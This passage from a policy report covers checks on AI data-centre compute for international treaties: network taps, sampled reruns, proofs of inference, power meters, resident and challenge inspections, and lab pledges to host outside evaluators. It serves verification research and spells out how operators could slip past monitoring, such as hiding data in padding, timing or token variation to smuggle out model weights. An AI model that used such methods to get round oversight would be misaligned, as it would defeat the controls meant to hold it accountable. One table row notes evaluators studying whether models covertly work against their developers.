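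Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe such a device for the outside connection. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper that MIRI published, covers the rest of the procedure. Together, the two designs give a check with six steps:

1. The tap hashes all data that enters or leaves the site and sends only the hashes to the inspectorate, which notes the time.
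2. The operator stores the original data and declares what each part of it was, for instance a customer's question and an approved model's answer.
3. The inspectorate picks some of the records at random.
4. The operator feeds the originals of those records into a closed facility, which hashes them again. A different hash means that someone has changed the data.
5. The facility runs the declared model on the recorded question and compares the result with the recorded answer.
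6. If they don't match, the two sides investigate, and the operator discloses more at each stage until they have an explanation.

As with the IAEA's electronic mailbox, the operator has to commit to its record before it knows what inspectors will check. If it spent Tuesday night training but declared the time as customer service, it would need questions and answers to fill the record. Invented answers would not match the rerun, and running the model to get genuine ones would use up chip time that the operator wanted for training.

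A tap on the site's outside connection cannot detect training that stays inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues designed theirs to stop the results of that training from leaving. An operator that tried to send out a new model disguised as customer answers would fail the rerun. Inspectors would need more taps on the network between the racks to detect the training itself. The group plans to describe those taps in later work.

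The operator might also hide data where a rerun would not reveal it, such as in a message's padding, in its header (the delivery details at the front) or in the gaps between messages. The device would therefore set all padding to zero, replace any header numbers the operator could choose with random ones that both sides help generate, and release all traffic on a fixed timetable. The operator could still leak some data, for example by faking hardware failures and encoding data in the point at which each answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leak only about one kilobit a day with 200,000 chips and a normal failure rate.

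Investigating mismatches may be harder than finding them, because a wrong hash could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. An operator can cheat and blame its equipment if inspectors dismiss mismatches as malfunctions, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every bug as a violation. The system overview recommends long testing beforehand so that both sides know what ordinary errors look like.

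### How many records inspectors need to check

If a share f of the records is false and inspectors check s of them at random, the chance that they pick at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^s

The formula does not include the total number of records, so a large site does not need a larger sample to detect the same share of false records. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of records are false and a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of catching at least one.

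At the site with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 0.064% of the site's total over six months. The share is the same whether the operator trained on every chip for 2.8 hours or on a few chips for weeks. Inspectors checking six months of records would need about 4,700 samples for a 95% chance of picking at least one false record. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 6.4% of the chip-hours, so 46 samples would be enough.

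Rerunning a sample of the records need not take many servers or much time. If each record covers one minute of one server's work, the site produces more than three billion records in six months. Ten servers that rerun work at a tenth of the original speed could check 4,700 of them in just over three days.

Inspectors could also spread the same effort over the whole period, because the hashes arrive continuously and nobody has to travel to request a record. The run of 10^24 FLOP takes 2.8 hours. If the operator completes it within one day, it fills 11.7% of that day's records, so a daily sample of 25 records has a 95% chance of including at least one from the run. Over six months, inspectors would check about 4,600 records, slightly fewer than in the single large check, and would learn of the run within about a day, though still too late to stop it.

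These figures depend on how the agreement treats missing records. If it lets an operator lose 0.1% of its data to faulty disks, the operator can delete every trace of the smaller run. The hashes would show that the records had existed, but the operator would have an accepted excuse for not producing them. The allowance for lost records must therefore be well below the share that a forbidden run would need. Genuine records could also fail their reruns. If one in 10,000 did, a sample of 4,700 would produce about one false alarm every two inspections.

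A more serious gap is that a rerun proves the declared work was genuine but doesn't rule out other work. An operator might finish a declared job in 30 seconds, report that it took a minute, and use the other 30 seconds for undeclared training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding up the computing in the declared jobs and comparing the total with an independent estimate of how much computing the chips did, for instance from power meters. How well this works depends on how precise the estimate is.

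### Shavit's scheme and what has changed since

Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version of such checks in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was holding. Developers would keep the data and intermediate model versions from every training run. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the developer which declared run each one came from. They would repeat short stretches of that run to confirm the answer.

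The sampling formula applies to chips as well as records. If a country has a million chips and 1,000 of them took part in a secret run, inspectors who check 3,000 random chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000, even if they don't know which data centre to suspect.

To rerun selected training steps, an inspector needs a log of the training data and intermediate models, which researchers call proof-of-learning. *OVIG* (2026) reports that exact repetition is difficult in training software built for speed. Its method compares the weight adjustments from the original run and the rerun, and accepts the small differences that different hardware produces even when the operator is honest. A wider tolerance causes fewer false alarms but lets an operator deviate further from the declared run without being detected.

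*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes another method, called AFTUNE, for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. AFTUNE divides the model's layers into blocks, stores the numbers that pass between blocks and gives the customer hashes of those numbers. The customer later chooses some layers and training steps to check. An inspectorate could use this method to check that a permitted training run stayed within its terms, though a government would try much harder to defeat the checks than a company that wanted to save on computing.

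Shavit's scheme depends on chips whose logs inspectors can trust. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the tamper-resistant connections and monitoring software this would require do not yet exist. Newer proposals therefore record activity with devices outside the chips, which also work with hardware already installed. Reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training, and a snapshot of the weights would show little while a chip is only generating practice answers for it.

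### Where the rerun takes place

Neither side will want to rely on the other's machines to rerun the sampled work. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid having to choose whose machines to use. It mathematically convinces the recipient that a statement is true (here, that a certain model produced a certain answer) and reveals nothing else.

| Method | What inspectors learn | Main weakness | Extra computing |
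|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun on hardware the inspectorate trusts | Exactly which program ran | The hardware may leak the operator's secrets | Small, because inspectors check only a sample |
| Rerun on hardware the operator trusts | Sizes of inputs and outputs, and whether the results match | Inspectors cannot read the program | Small, for the same reason |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether the declared computation took place | Proofs are very slow to produce | About a million times the original work in one informal test on tiny models |

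Inspectors or their software can examine the program and the model on hardware that the inspectorate trusts. They would still have to decide whether a program trains a model, and an operator could write its code to make this hard to tell. One remedy is to allow only programs and models from an approved list.

Rerunning a recorded workload is a useful check only if an honest rerun gives the same answer, and AI models often give different ones. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, which can be enough to change the next word a model produces. Cankaya and colleagues report that work by Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, among others, showed that inference can repeat bit for bit if the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together stay the same. DeepSeek has since released software for its V4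 model that gives identical results even when requests are grouped differently. Thinking Machines reportedly puts the overhead of its version at about 5%, and DeepSeek describes its own as minimal. Both estimates come from the developers, but commercial use makes them more convincing than a laboratory result would be.

Where exact repetition is not possible, a dishonest operator can hide messages in the variation. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues developed a way to check a model's answers for stolen weights hidden this way. From their results, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator could still hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could send out 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The calculation assumes that the operator controls every answer and runs the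 site at full capacity, but it is still a good reason to require exactly repeatable inference rather than accept approximate matches.

Zero-knowledge proofs have long been too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) calls the computation needed for full proofs prohibitive and proposes a lighter method. The operator commits to a record of the whole calculation and reveals only randomly chosen paths through it. In tests on Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, and on an image-recognition model, this was faster than full proofs, which took minutes.

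Sampling makes even very slow proofs more practical. If a proof takes a million times as much computing as the original token, a site that sets aside 0.1% of its capacity can prove one token in a billion. For 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, that is about 17,000 proofs a day. This would catch widespread falsification but not a short burst, because an operator could falsify about a billion tokens before it should expect one to be sampled. If each falsified token carried 30 kilobytes of the model's internal data, a rough estimate for a large current model, the operator could move 30 terabytes between racks unnoticed. The proofs may also take thousands of times more computing if they have to cover every token of a long conversation.

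The computation needed to prove what a workload did is falling. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers, describes real-time proofs of inference for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs could also cover training, where governments currently depend on developers' own reports.

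### Limiting what can lie behind each answer

An inspectorate that cannot read the operator's program might still rule out training from the amount of data and computing that each output needs. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) starts from this idea. It calls a site's work compartmentalised if it divides into separate jobs, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing.

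Inference divides naturally in this way. Given a fixed model and its software, a customer's question is enough to reproduce the answer. Even a million-token question takes only about 2 megabytes at two bytes per token. The final weights of a training run, by contrast, depend on all its training data. The 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3 would take about 30 terabytes, 15 million times as much as the million-token question.

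Dividing the training into jobs as small as a customer's question would still break the limit, because each job would have to start from the half-trained model that the previous one produced. That model is not part of the fixed package, so it would have to enter as input. At about eight bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights would take up 8 terabytes, or four million times the size of the long question.

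Inspectors could check a site by having a small facility reproduce randomly chosen outputs from the fixed package and the declared inputs, and they would not need to see the package. If the facility reproduces an output within the agreed limits, that output cannot have depended on a large hidden training run. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass such tests while carrying out a frontier training run, even with training methods invented for the purpose.

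The argument looks strong for large models, because an operator would have to compress its data by a factor of millions. It is weaker for small models, because the training state of a model with a billion weights is about 8 gigabytes, only 4,000 times the size of the long question. A site whose customers upload hours of video would also need a much higher input limit, which would reduce the margin further.

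Reinforcement learning is harder to exclude. The sceptical analysis *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that current methods for verifying inference are probably ineffective because of this. A developer could use 95% of its chips, all under verification, to generate practice answers, and secretly train on them with the other 5%. The verified chips would pass every rerun because they really would be doing inference.

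A list of approved models would limit the use of verified chips for secret reinforcement learning. This training normally updates the model and then has the new version write the next practice answers. If the verified chips are allowed to run only an approved model, the operator has to keep using answers from the old version, which should become less useful as the secret model changes. The operator might try to disguise small updates as customer data, so inspectors would have to limit what enters the site as well as what leaves it. Periodic memory wipes would also remove any updates that got through.

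### Power, heat, cameras and seals

Sensors outside the machines can provide an independent estimate of total computing, which reruns do not. A power meter is the obvious choice because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham examined how much work an operator could hide from a perfectly accurate, tamper-proof meter.

The main problem is that the energy per operation varies. In tests on Nvidia A100s, it ranged from about 0.8 picojoules for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit arithmetic on the numbers that required the most energy. An operator could do its declared work with little energy, let inspectors believe that it used more, and spend the difference on training. Even if inspectors can confirm that the declared work used a 16-bit format, its energy per operation still varies by a factor of two.

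In that case, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because they measure capacity in 16-bit operations, and hidden 8-bit work runs twice as fast. Real schedules might never reach this upper bound, but they constructed a schedule that hides at least 41%. If inspectors can also rerun the declared work under the conditions they observed, and impose further restrictions, the bound falls to 5.9%.

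If these shares also applied to 100,000 H100s working in 8-bit format, 41% of capacity could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. At 5.9%, that would take about 99 days, and 10^24 operations would take one day. A power meter combined with reruns might therefore help enforce a high limit, but would do little to enforce a low one. The extrapolation is rough because the tests covered individual chips of an older type and relied on the chips' own energy counters.

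The study measured how much computing took place, not what kind. At the AViD workshop, Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp discussed early work on using power signals to sort computing into broad types without revealing secrets. There seems to be no published figure for how accurately an outside power meter can distinguish training from inference when an operator tries to disguise one as the other. Kimpson and colleagues report that software that classifies work from the chips' own readings becomes less accurate when operators disguise the work. They leave thermal cameras, microphones and antennas for later studies.

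Coarse sensors are still useful. A hall that an operator has declared idle should not be warm, and a sudden change in power use can help inspectors choose which hours to sample more heavily. The workshop summary also points out that coarse readings reveal fewer commercial secrets, so a host may accept them sooner.

The IAEA uses cameras and seals to keep inspectors' earlier findings valid between visits. Once inspectors have measured a container's contents and sealed it, an intact seal at the next visit saves them from measuring everything again. At a data centre, seals and cameras could protect the taps and their cables in the same way. The system overview proposes that cameras or guards continuously watch who enters and which devices they touch. Other sensors would raise an alarm if the servers gave off suspicious radio signals or sounds. Inspectors would examine the taps, seals and sensors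 only occasionally, at random.

Cameras also depend on the host's cooperation. From February 2021, Iran let some of the IAEA's cameras keep running but withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed many of the cameras. An operator could similarly refuse to hand over the original records that were hashed. The inspectorate would know which records were missing, but it would need a rule that treats a refusal as a violation.

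### Whether operators can keep their secrets

Rerunning a recorded workload requires the model's weights. The weights and training methods are an AI company's most valuable property, so an operator may reasonably worry that a foreign government will use inspections to steal them.

Under the proposal, confidential data never leaves the site. The closed facility stands inside the operator's perimeter, has no connection to the outside, and releases only an answer in an agreed form, such as "match" or "no match". A splitter in the optical cable gives the operator a copy of every signal sent to the inspectorate, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes. If an enclosure leaked one kilobit per second, a thief would need about 250 years to extract a model with a trillion one-byte weights.

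This protects large files much better than short secrets. A description of a new training method might fit in a few pages, which could leak within minutes at the same rate. Trusted execution environments help somewhat. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers them usable today for low-sensitivity computations on a limited scale, but the workshop summary describes them as generally unsuitable for frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes.

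Under this system, an operator would have to keep every question and answer for as long as inspectors might ask for them, which could expose customers' secrets. Cankaya and colleagues allow for about 200 bytes of packaging around each token, so at 2,000 tokens per second per chip, a site with 100,000 chips could produce about 630 petabytes in six months, before compression. They expect storage to take only a negligible share of a data centre's budget, but the privacy risk could matter more than the cost. If inspectors sampled every day, an agreement could let the operator delete records after a few weeks, though inspectors would then be unable to investigate an old run.

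A host that rejects all reruns could instead accept the traffic caps that Lucid Computing proposes, which do not require anyone to analyse the traffic or repeat any work. Inspectors would learn less, and would have to rely on uncertain estimates of how much such caps slow training.

### What engineers have built so far

Work on most of these components has started, but no one is known to have run a complete system at a large data centre.

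| Component | State in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Taps with reruns | Amodo Design is building a pilot on one rack of H200s | Sites with more than 1,000 racks |
| Device for the outside connection | Detailed design, and a software simulation that handled 39 megabits per second | A single link at a large site may carry 100 gigabits per second |
| Power measurement | Tests on individual A100s | Outside meters and whole racks |
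| Zero-knowledge proofs | Tests on small models | Frontier models at an affordable cost |
| Compartmentalisation | A set of protocols and an argument for their security | Use at a working data centre |

Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their device within a few months, and they point out that faster equipment for cleaning network traffic already exists. So the slow simulation is probably not a fundamental obstacle. It is harder to judge whether the whole system can withstand a determined opponent.

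Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the most relevant trial, now under way at Lucid Computing, which has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team attacks the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is a much better test than a company's own demonstration, though a hired team with a limited budget is still a weak substitute for a hostile state.

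A state could build an exact copy of the monitoring system and practise on it in secret until an attack worked every time. It could also tamper with equipment before installation. The system overview therefore proposes having several simple devices from different suppliers calculate each hash, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them at once. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around both built-in and external monitoring until much more research has been done. An inspectorate starting today could use records to direct its visits and catch careless violations, but it would be unwise to visit a large site less often because its records looked clean.

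## Resident inspectors and inspections on suspicion

If a data centre's records might be false, an inspectorate has reason to keep people at the site who can question engineers, follow cables and notice anything odd. Resident inspectors, who are posted to one facility for months or years, do this in several American industries, and the United States and the Soviet Union once posted them outside each other's missile factories. But they can only watch facilities the inspectorate knows about. To reach undeclared data centres, a treaty also needs a right to demand inspections on suspicion.

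### Inspectors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has posted resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. They walk through the plant, watch safety tests, attend the operator's meetings and read its fault records. NRC rules entitle them to the same immediate access as regular employees and forbid plant staff to announce that an inspector has arrived. To keep residents from growing too close to the people they inspect, the NRC bars them from owning shares in plant operators, sends supervisors to check their work and has limited their time at one site to seven years.

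Residents can still overlook a problem that develops in front of them. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had spread for years while residents worked there, and air filters had repeatedly clogged with rust. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found the damage. Residents at a data centre could get used to unexplained jobs in the same way, so an inspectorate should also send specialists who have never seen the site.

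At American slaughterhouses, government inspectors examine every cow, pig or sheep before slaughter and every carcass afterwards. A plant may not slaughter without inspectors, so it has to stop if the government withdraws them. Federal law makes it a felony for an inspector to accept a gift from a company. Plants that only process meat usually see an inspector at least once per shift.

Even frequent inspections help only if someone acts on the findings. At a Boar's Head meat plant in Virginia, inspectors recorded 69 violations in the year to August 2024. The plant kept running until investigators linked its products to a listeria outbreak that killed ten people.

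The INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, gave resident inspectors a narrower role. Up to 30 American inspectors at a time lived near a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. They monitored the gates and could not go inside. The Votkinsk factory still made the permitted SS-25 missile, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The Americans therefore measured any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, X-rayed missile containers and could open as many as eight containers a year. Friendship with the host was less of a danger because each team worked for the rival government. But the inspectors had no power to stop a shipment, so when Soviet officials sent missiles out of the factory in March 1990 without letting the Americans X-ray them, the inspectors could only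 protest.

Gate monitoring would work for chips, which leave a data centre by lorry, but a finished model can be sent out over the network. The network taps described in the previous section would have to monitor outgoing data.

Resident inspectors could detect a run much sooner than visiting inspectors if they could read reliable job logs. In the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run at a site with 100,000 H100s, weekly visits left less than five days for analysis and a response. Checking the logs every morning would leave nearly 11 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP could still finish overnight. Keeping two inspectors on duty at all hours would take ten or eleven people per site, and they would still need an automatic alarm to flag which of thousands of jobs to examine.

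### Inspecting the whole company

In August 2026, AI Frontiers published a proposal for "whole-lab inspection", under which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and see everything, including internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but they could not change anything.

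The proposal mainly responds to people who think a slowdown has to wait for better verification technology. AI Frontiers argues that most AI companies already save logs of the jobs they run and record employees' screens and keystrokes, so an inspectorate would only need permission to read these records. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computing and ask what each is for. They could also have AI agents search the company's files for possible violations.

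Access to engineers' messages and code would give inspectors information that no power meter or network tap can provide. The messages may explain why a job ran, and a large training run needs many people, who discuss it. Inspectors might even be able to detect reinforcement learning, because they could see in the code where the model's practice answers go.

But the claim that no new technology is necessary is too strong. The logs come from the company's own systems, and a state that wanted to cheat could order the company to keep a second set. Inspectors might notice missing people or inconsistent jobs, but that depends on alertness, which failed at Davis-Besse. Whole-lab inspection could begin sooner than the technical schemes, and would probably work best at a company where some employees did not want to cheat.

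AI Frontiers concedes that such inspections would make companies transparent to auditors from a competing country. It argues that this would change little, because states can already steal the same secrets by hacking, bribing or coercing employees, and staff take ideas with them when they change jobs. But an inspector with a login would get nearly all of the information at once, whereas spying yields only part of it, late and at some risk. The article's comparison with warhead inspections is also weaker than it looks, because inspectors who read an AI company's code would learn how its systems work. Under New START, the host could cover its warheads, so inspectors counted them without learning how they worked.

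Another objection is that a government could run a secret project outside the inspected companies. An AI Frontiers article proposes looking for one by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the computing that companies declare, and then checking satellite images and electricity use. If a country refused or expelled inspectors, the article suggests that its rival could still slow it down with export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Such measures might deter a refusal, but they could also start the kind of conflict that inspections are meant to prevent.

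### What became of the September pledges

Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they will let outsiders work inside their companies, though to assess the safety of their models, not to enforce a limit on training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company on 12 September to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the same approach, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

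The negotiations that followed were largely about protecting secrets. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and one idea was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. The companies were less worried about the risk that the NRC's rules guard against, which is that inspectors become too loyal to the operator.

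On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, this access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

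OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares the arrangements.

| Company | Evaluator | Reported team or length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people | Risks, incidents and company practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Narrow review; needs approval to publish | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Early stage | Model evaluations and adversarial testing |
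| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developers |
| OpenAI | METR | Not reported | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Not reported | What happens inside models during training |

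OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

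The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, which was the main purpose of the pledge. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

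None of these accounts mentions evaluators at a data centre or checks on which chips a company uses for training. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers details of its computing too sensitive to publish, but they are not among the categories it withholds from METR. METR may therefore be able to see how Anthropic uses its chips, though nobody has announced that METR will audit this. At OpenAI, METR is examining one selected run, so it wouldn't learn from this whether the company had another.

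Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially independent of the company and hold no shares in it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR accepts no payment for evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them (METR's *Featured Research*). But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and can presumably decline to invite them back, whereas a power plant cannot choose its NRC inspectors.

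It is too early to judge the results. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators had begun work, and proposed requiring them by law. By then, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but nothing under the embedded team's name.

Anthropic volunteered for oversight by an American nonprofit but withheld its model architecture, because evaluators may also work for other companies. In a whole-lab inspection, it would be very unlikely to show that architecture to Chinese officials unless its government ordered it to.

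### How a challenge inspection works

A challenge inspection is a visit that one country demands because it suspects another of a violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it can take place anywhere on the other country's territory, including undeclared sites. The accusing country can first ask for an explanation, which the accused must give within ten days, or demand an inspection immediately.

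| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A member sends the OPCW its request, with the location and the suspected violation | None |
| The Executive Council may stop a frivolous or abusive request | 12 hours after it receives the request |
| The OPCW tells the host which site it will inspect | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country's point of entry |
| The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site | 12 hours after the team reaches the point of entry |
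| The host brings the team to the edge of the site | 36 hours after the team reaches the point of entry |
| The host lets the team in, under managed access | 108 hours after the team reaches the point of entry |
| The team inspects the site | Up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| The team submits its final report | 30 days after the inspection ends |

A requested inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the council's 41 members (three-quarters) vote against it, so a small group of the accused country's allies cannot block the visit. The accused country has no vote.

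If the host rejects the requested boundary of the area under inspection, it has to propose another, and the two sides can negotiate at the site for up to 72 of the 108 hours. Meanwhile, inspectors watch the exits and may search departing vehicles. After the final report, the Executive Council considers whether a violation took place and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the costs.

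Including the minimum notice, the host can keep inspectors outside for five days. In that time, 100,000 H100s can perform 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the operator can erase any number of files. Hiding the data centre would be much harder. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so the site's 12,500 servers weigh more than 1,600 tonnes, and the exit records should include any lorries that leave during the last four days. The host could falsify those records before the inspectors reached the site, but satellite images might still show the lorries. These deadlines are therefore reasonable for finding an undeclared data centre, but too long for inspectors to prove what its chips were used for in the previous week.

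### The IAEA's quicker right of access

The Additional Protocol lets inspectors visit any place on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice. These visits are called complementary access. If inspectors are already on the site for a routine inspection or to check the plant's design, they need to give only two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country. If the state cannot admit them to one of those places, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way.

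The IAEA itself decides when to make "complementary access" visits, so no government has to accuse another publicly. It does not need to suspect a violation before it visits a nuclear site, though it is not allowed to check everything as a matter of routine. Inspectors have typically used complementary access more than a hundred times a year. By contrast, no country is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it came into force in 1997.

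A state can delay inspectors' access even when the notice period is short. In January 2020, the IAEA asked Iran to let inspectors take samples at two undeclared locations. Iran refused until August, and inspectors collected the samples at the end of that month and in September. They still found uranium particles, which can survive such a delay, but a data centre operator could use the same time to permanently delete training records.

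### Why governments hold back

Governments have had plenty of occasions to use the challenge procedure for chemical weapons. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain accused Russia but asked the OPCW only to identify the poison. In October 2021, 45 countries sent Russia formal questions about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia answered with questions of its own, and no government demanded an inspection.

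An accuser has a lot to lose if the inspectors find nothing. The accused country can claim that it has proved its innocence, even if it simply had time to remove the evidence, and later accusations will be harder to believe. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the site, and could then lose a spy or access to communications it was intercepting. And it has to expect the accused country to demand an inspection in return, perhaps of a military laboratory that has nothing to do with the dispute.

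A well-supported accusation can also make things worse. In February 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection, its procedure for suspicious cases, at two undeclared sites in North Korea. Measurements of plutonium did not match the country's declaration, and American satellite photographs suggested that the sites held nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and the next month announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments might similarly tolerate a suspicious building if they fear that an accusation would cause an AI treaty to collapse.

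A small annual quota could make such requests less dramatic. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, governments in Europe and North America could demand to inspect an area where they suspected unannounced military activity. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, but it could not refuse one within that quota. The United States carried out the first in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk, and such visits became fairly routine over the following decades. If a country used its three requests every year under an AI treaty, each one would not be a grave accusation. The inspectorate could also have its own right to request inspections, as the IAEA does.

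### Evidence of an undeclared data centre

Inspectors can't search every warehouse in a country, so they need evidence of where to look. At Colossus 1's ratio of power to chips, a hidden site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 136 megawatts. It would need power lines or generators and extensive cooling equipment, most of it outdoors, where satellites could photograph it.

In 2025, the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the gas turbines powering the Colossus data centre were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, photographed the site from the air with a thermal camera and found heat coming from 33. The charity exposed this discrepancy without entering the building, but it already knew where to look, and its pictures could not show what the chips were computing.

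Each kind of evidence has a different weakness. Chip makers' sales records can show that 100,000 chips are missing, but not where they are. Satellite images can show a large building with cooling equipment, but it may be a cold store or an ordinary data centre. Electricity records can link the missing chips to the building, but a hostile government would probably control them. An engineer who worked at the site could say where it is and what it is used for, but foreign inspectors could do little to protect the engineer or rule out a personal grudge. Employees take a risk even in an open society. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly over information they had shared in an outside collaboration, and thezvi thinks this may discourage others.

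A calculation with invented numbers shows why a treaty should expect several kinds of evidence. Suppose that one hidden data centre stands among 2,000 industrial sites, and that satellite analysts flag a data centre 90% of the time but wrongly flag 2% of other sites. They will flag about 40 innocent sites, so any flagged site has only about a 2% chance of being the data centre. If electricity records are equally accurate and their errors are independent of the analysts' errors, a site flagged by both has about a 50% chance. A third independent source of the same accuracy raises it to about 98%. These figures are optimistic because real errors are seldom fully independent. The same steelworks, for example, may look suspicious both in satellite images and in electricity records.

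Small sites would mostly escape this kind of search. A thousand H100s draw about 1.4 megawatts, no more than a large office building. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, missing chips and informers would be the main clues, and investigators would have less than two weeks to follow them up once training began, compared with years under a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

### Using residents and challenges together

Resident inspectors make cheating at declared sites riskier, which gives a determined state more reason to build a secret one. xAI says it built the first stage of Colossus, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days inside a disused factory, which was exceptionally fast. Even at that pace, analysts would have about four months to spot the work in satellite images before training began, and a five-day dispute over access would take up little of that time. At a declared site the chips are already running, so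 it helps that residents can enter without waiting for permission.

Residents can also supply evidence for a challenge. If 1,000 chips leave a declared site as "faulty", a resident can record their serial numbers and ask the manufacturer whether they arrived for repair. A whole-lab inspector might notice that 50 experienced engineers had stopped coming to work. Missing chips or absent engineers would be specific enough evidence to justify looking for another site, and the inspectorate could present it without exposing a government's spies.

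A treaty would also need rules for when a host blocks the visit. It could suspend the host's permission to train at its declared sites until inspectors had entered the suspected one. Resident inspectors at the declared sites could confirm that training had stopped. The host would lose training time for every day it delayed, but a government that expected enough from its secret model might accept the loss.

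## Complete schemes proposed for AI, compared

Most proposals for checking AI data centres cover one part of the process, such as a network tap or a right to demand visits. Only a few also set out what operators may not do, who inspects them and what happens when the evidence is unclear. The most detailed is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It replaces periodic visits with continuous inspection, but lets the United States or China block some of the decisions that would make inspection effective.

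### Continuous inspection in MIRI's draft treaty

The draft's two main limits, also used in the timing calculations, require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. A third limit caps further training of a pre-trained model at 10^23 FLOP, mainly to stop operators from improving models that predate the treaty. A site with 100,000 H100s would reach that cap in 17 minutes, and one with 1,000 in a little over a day.

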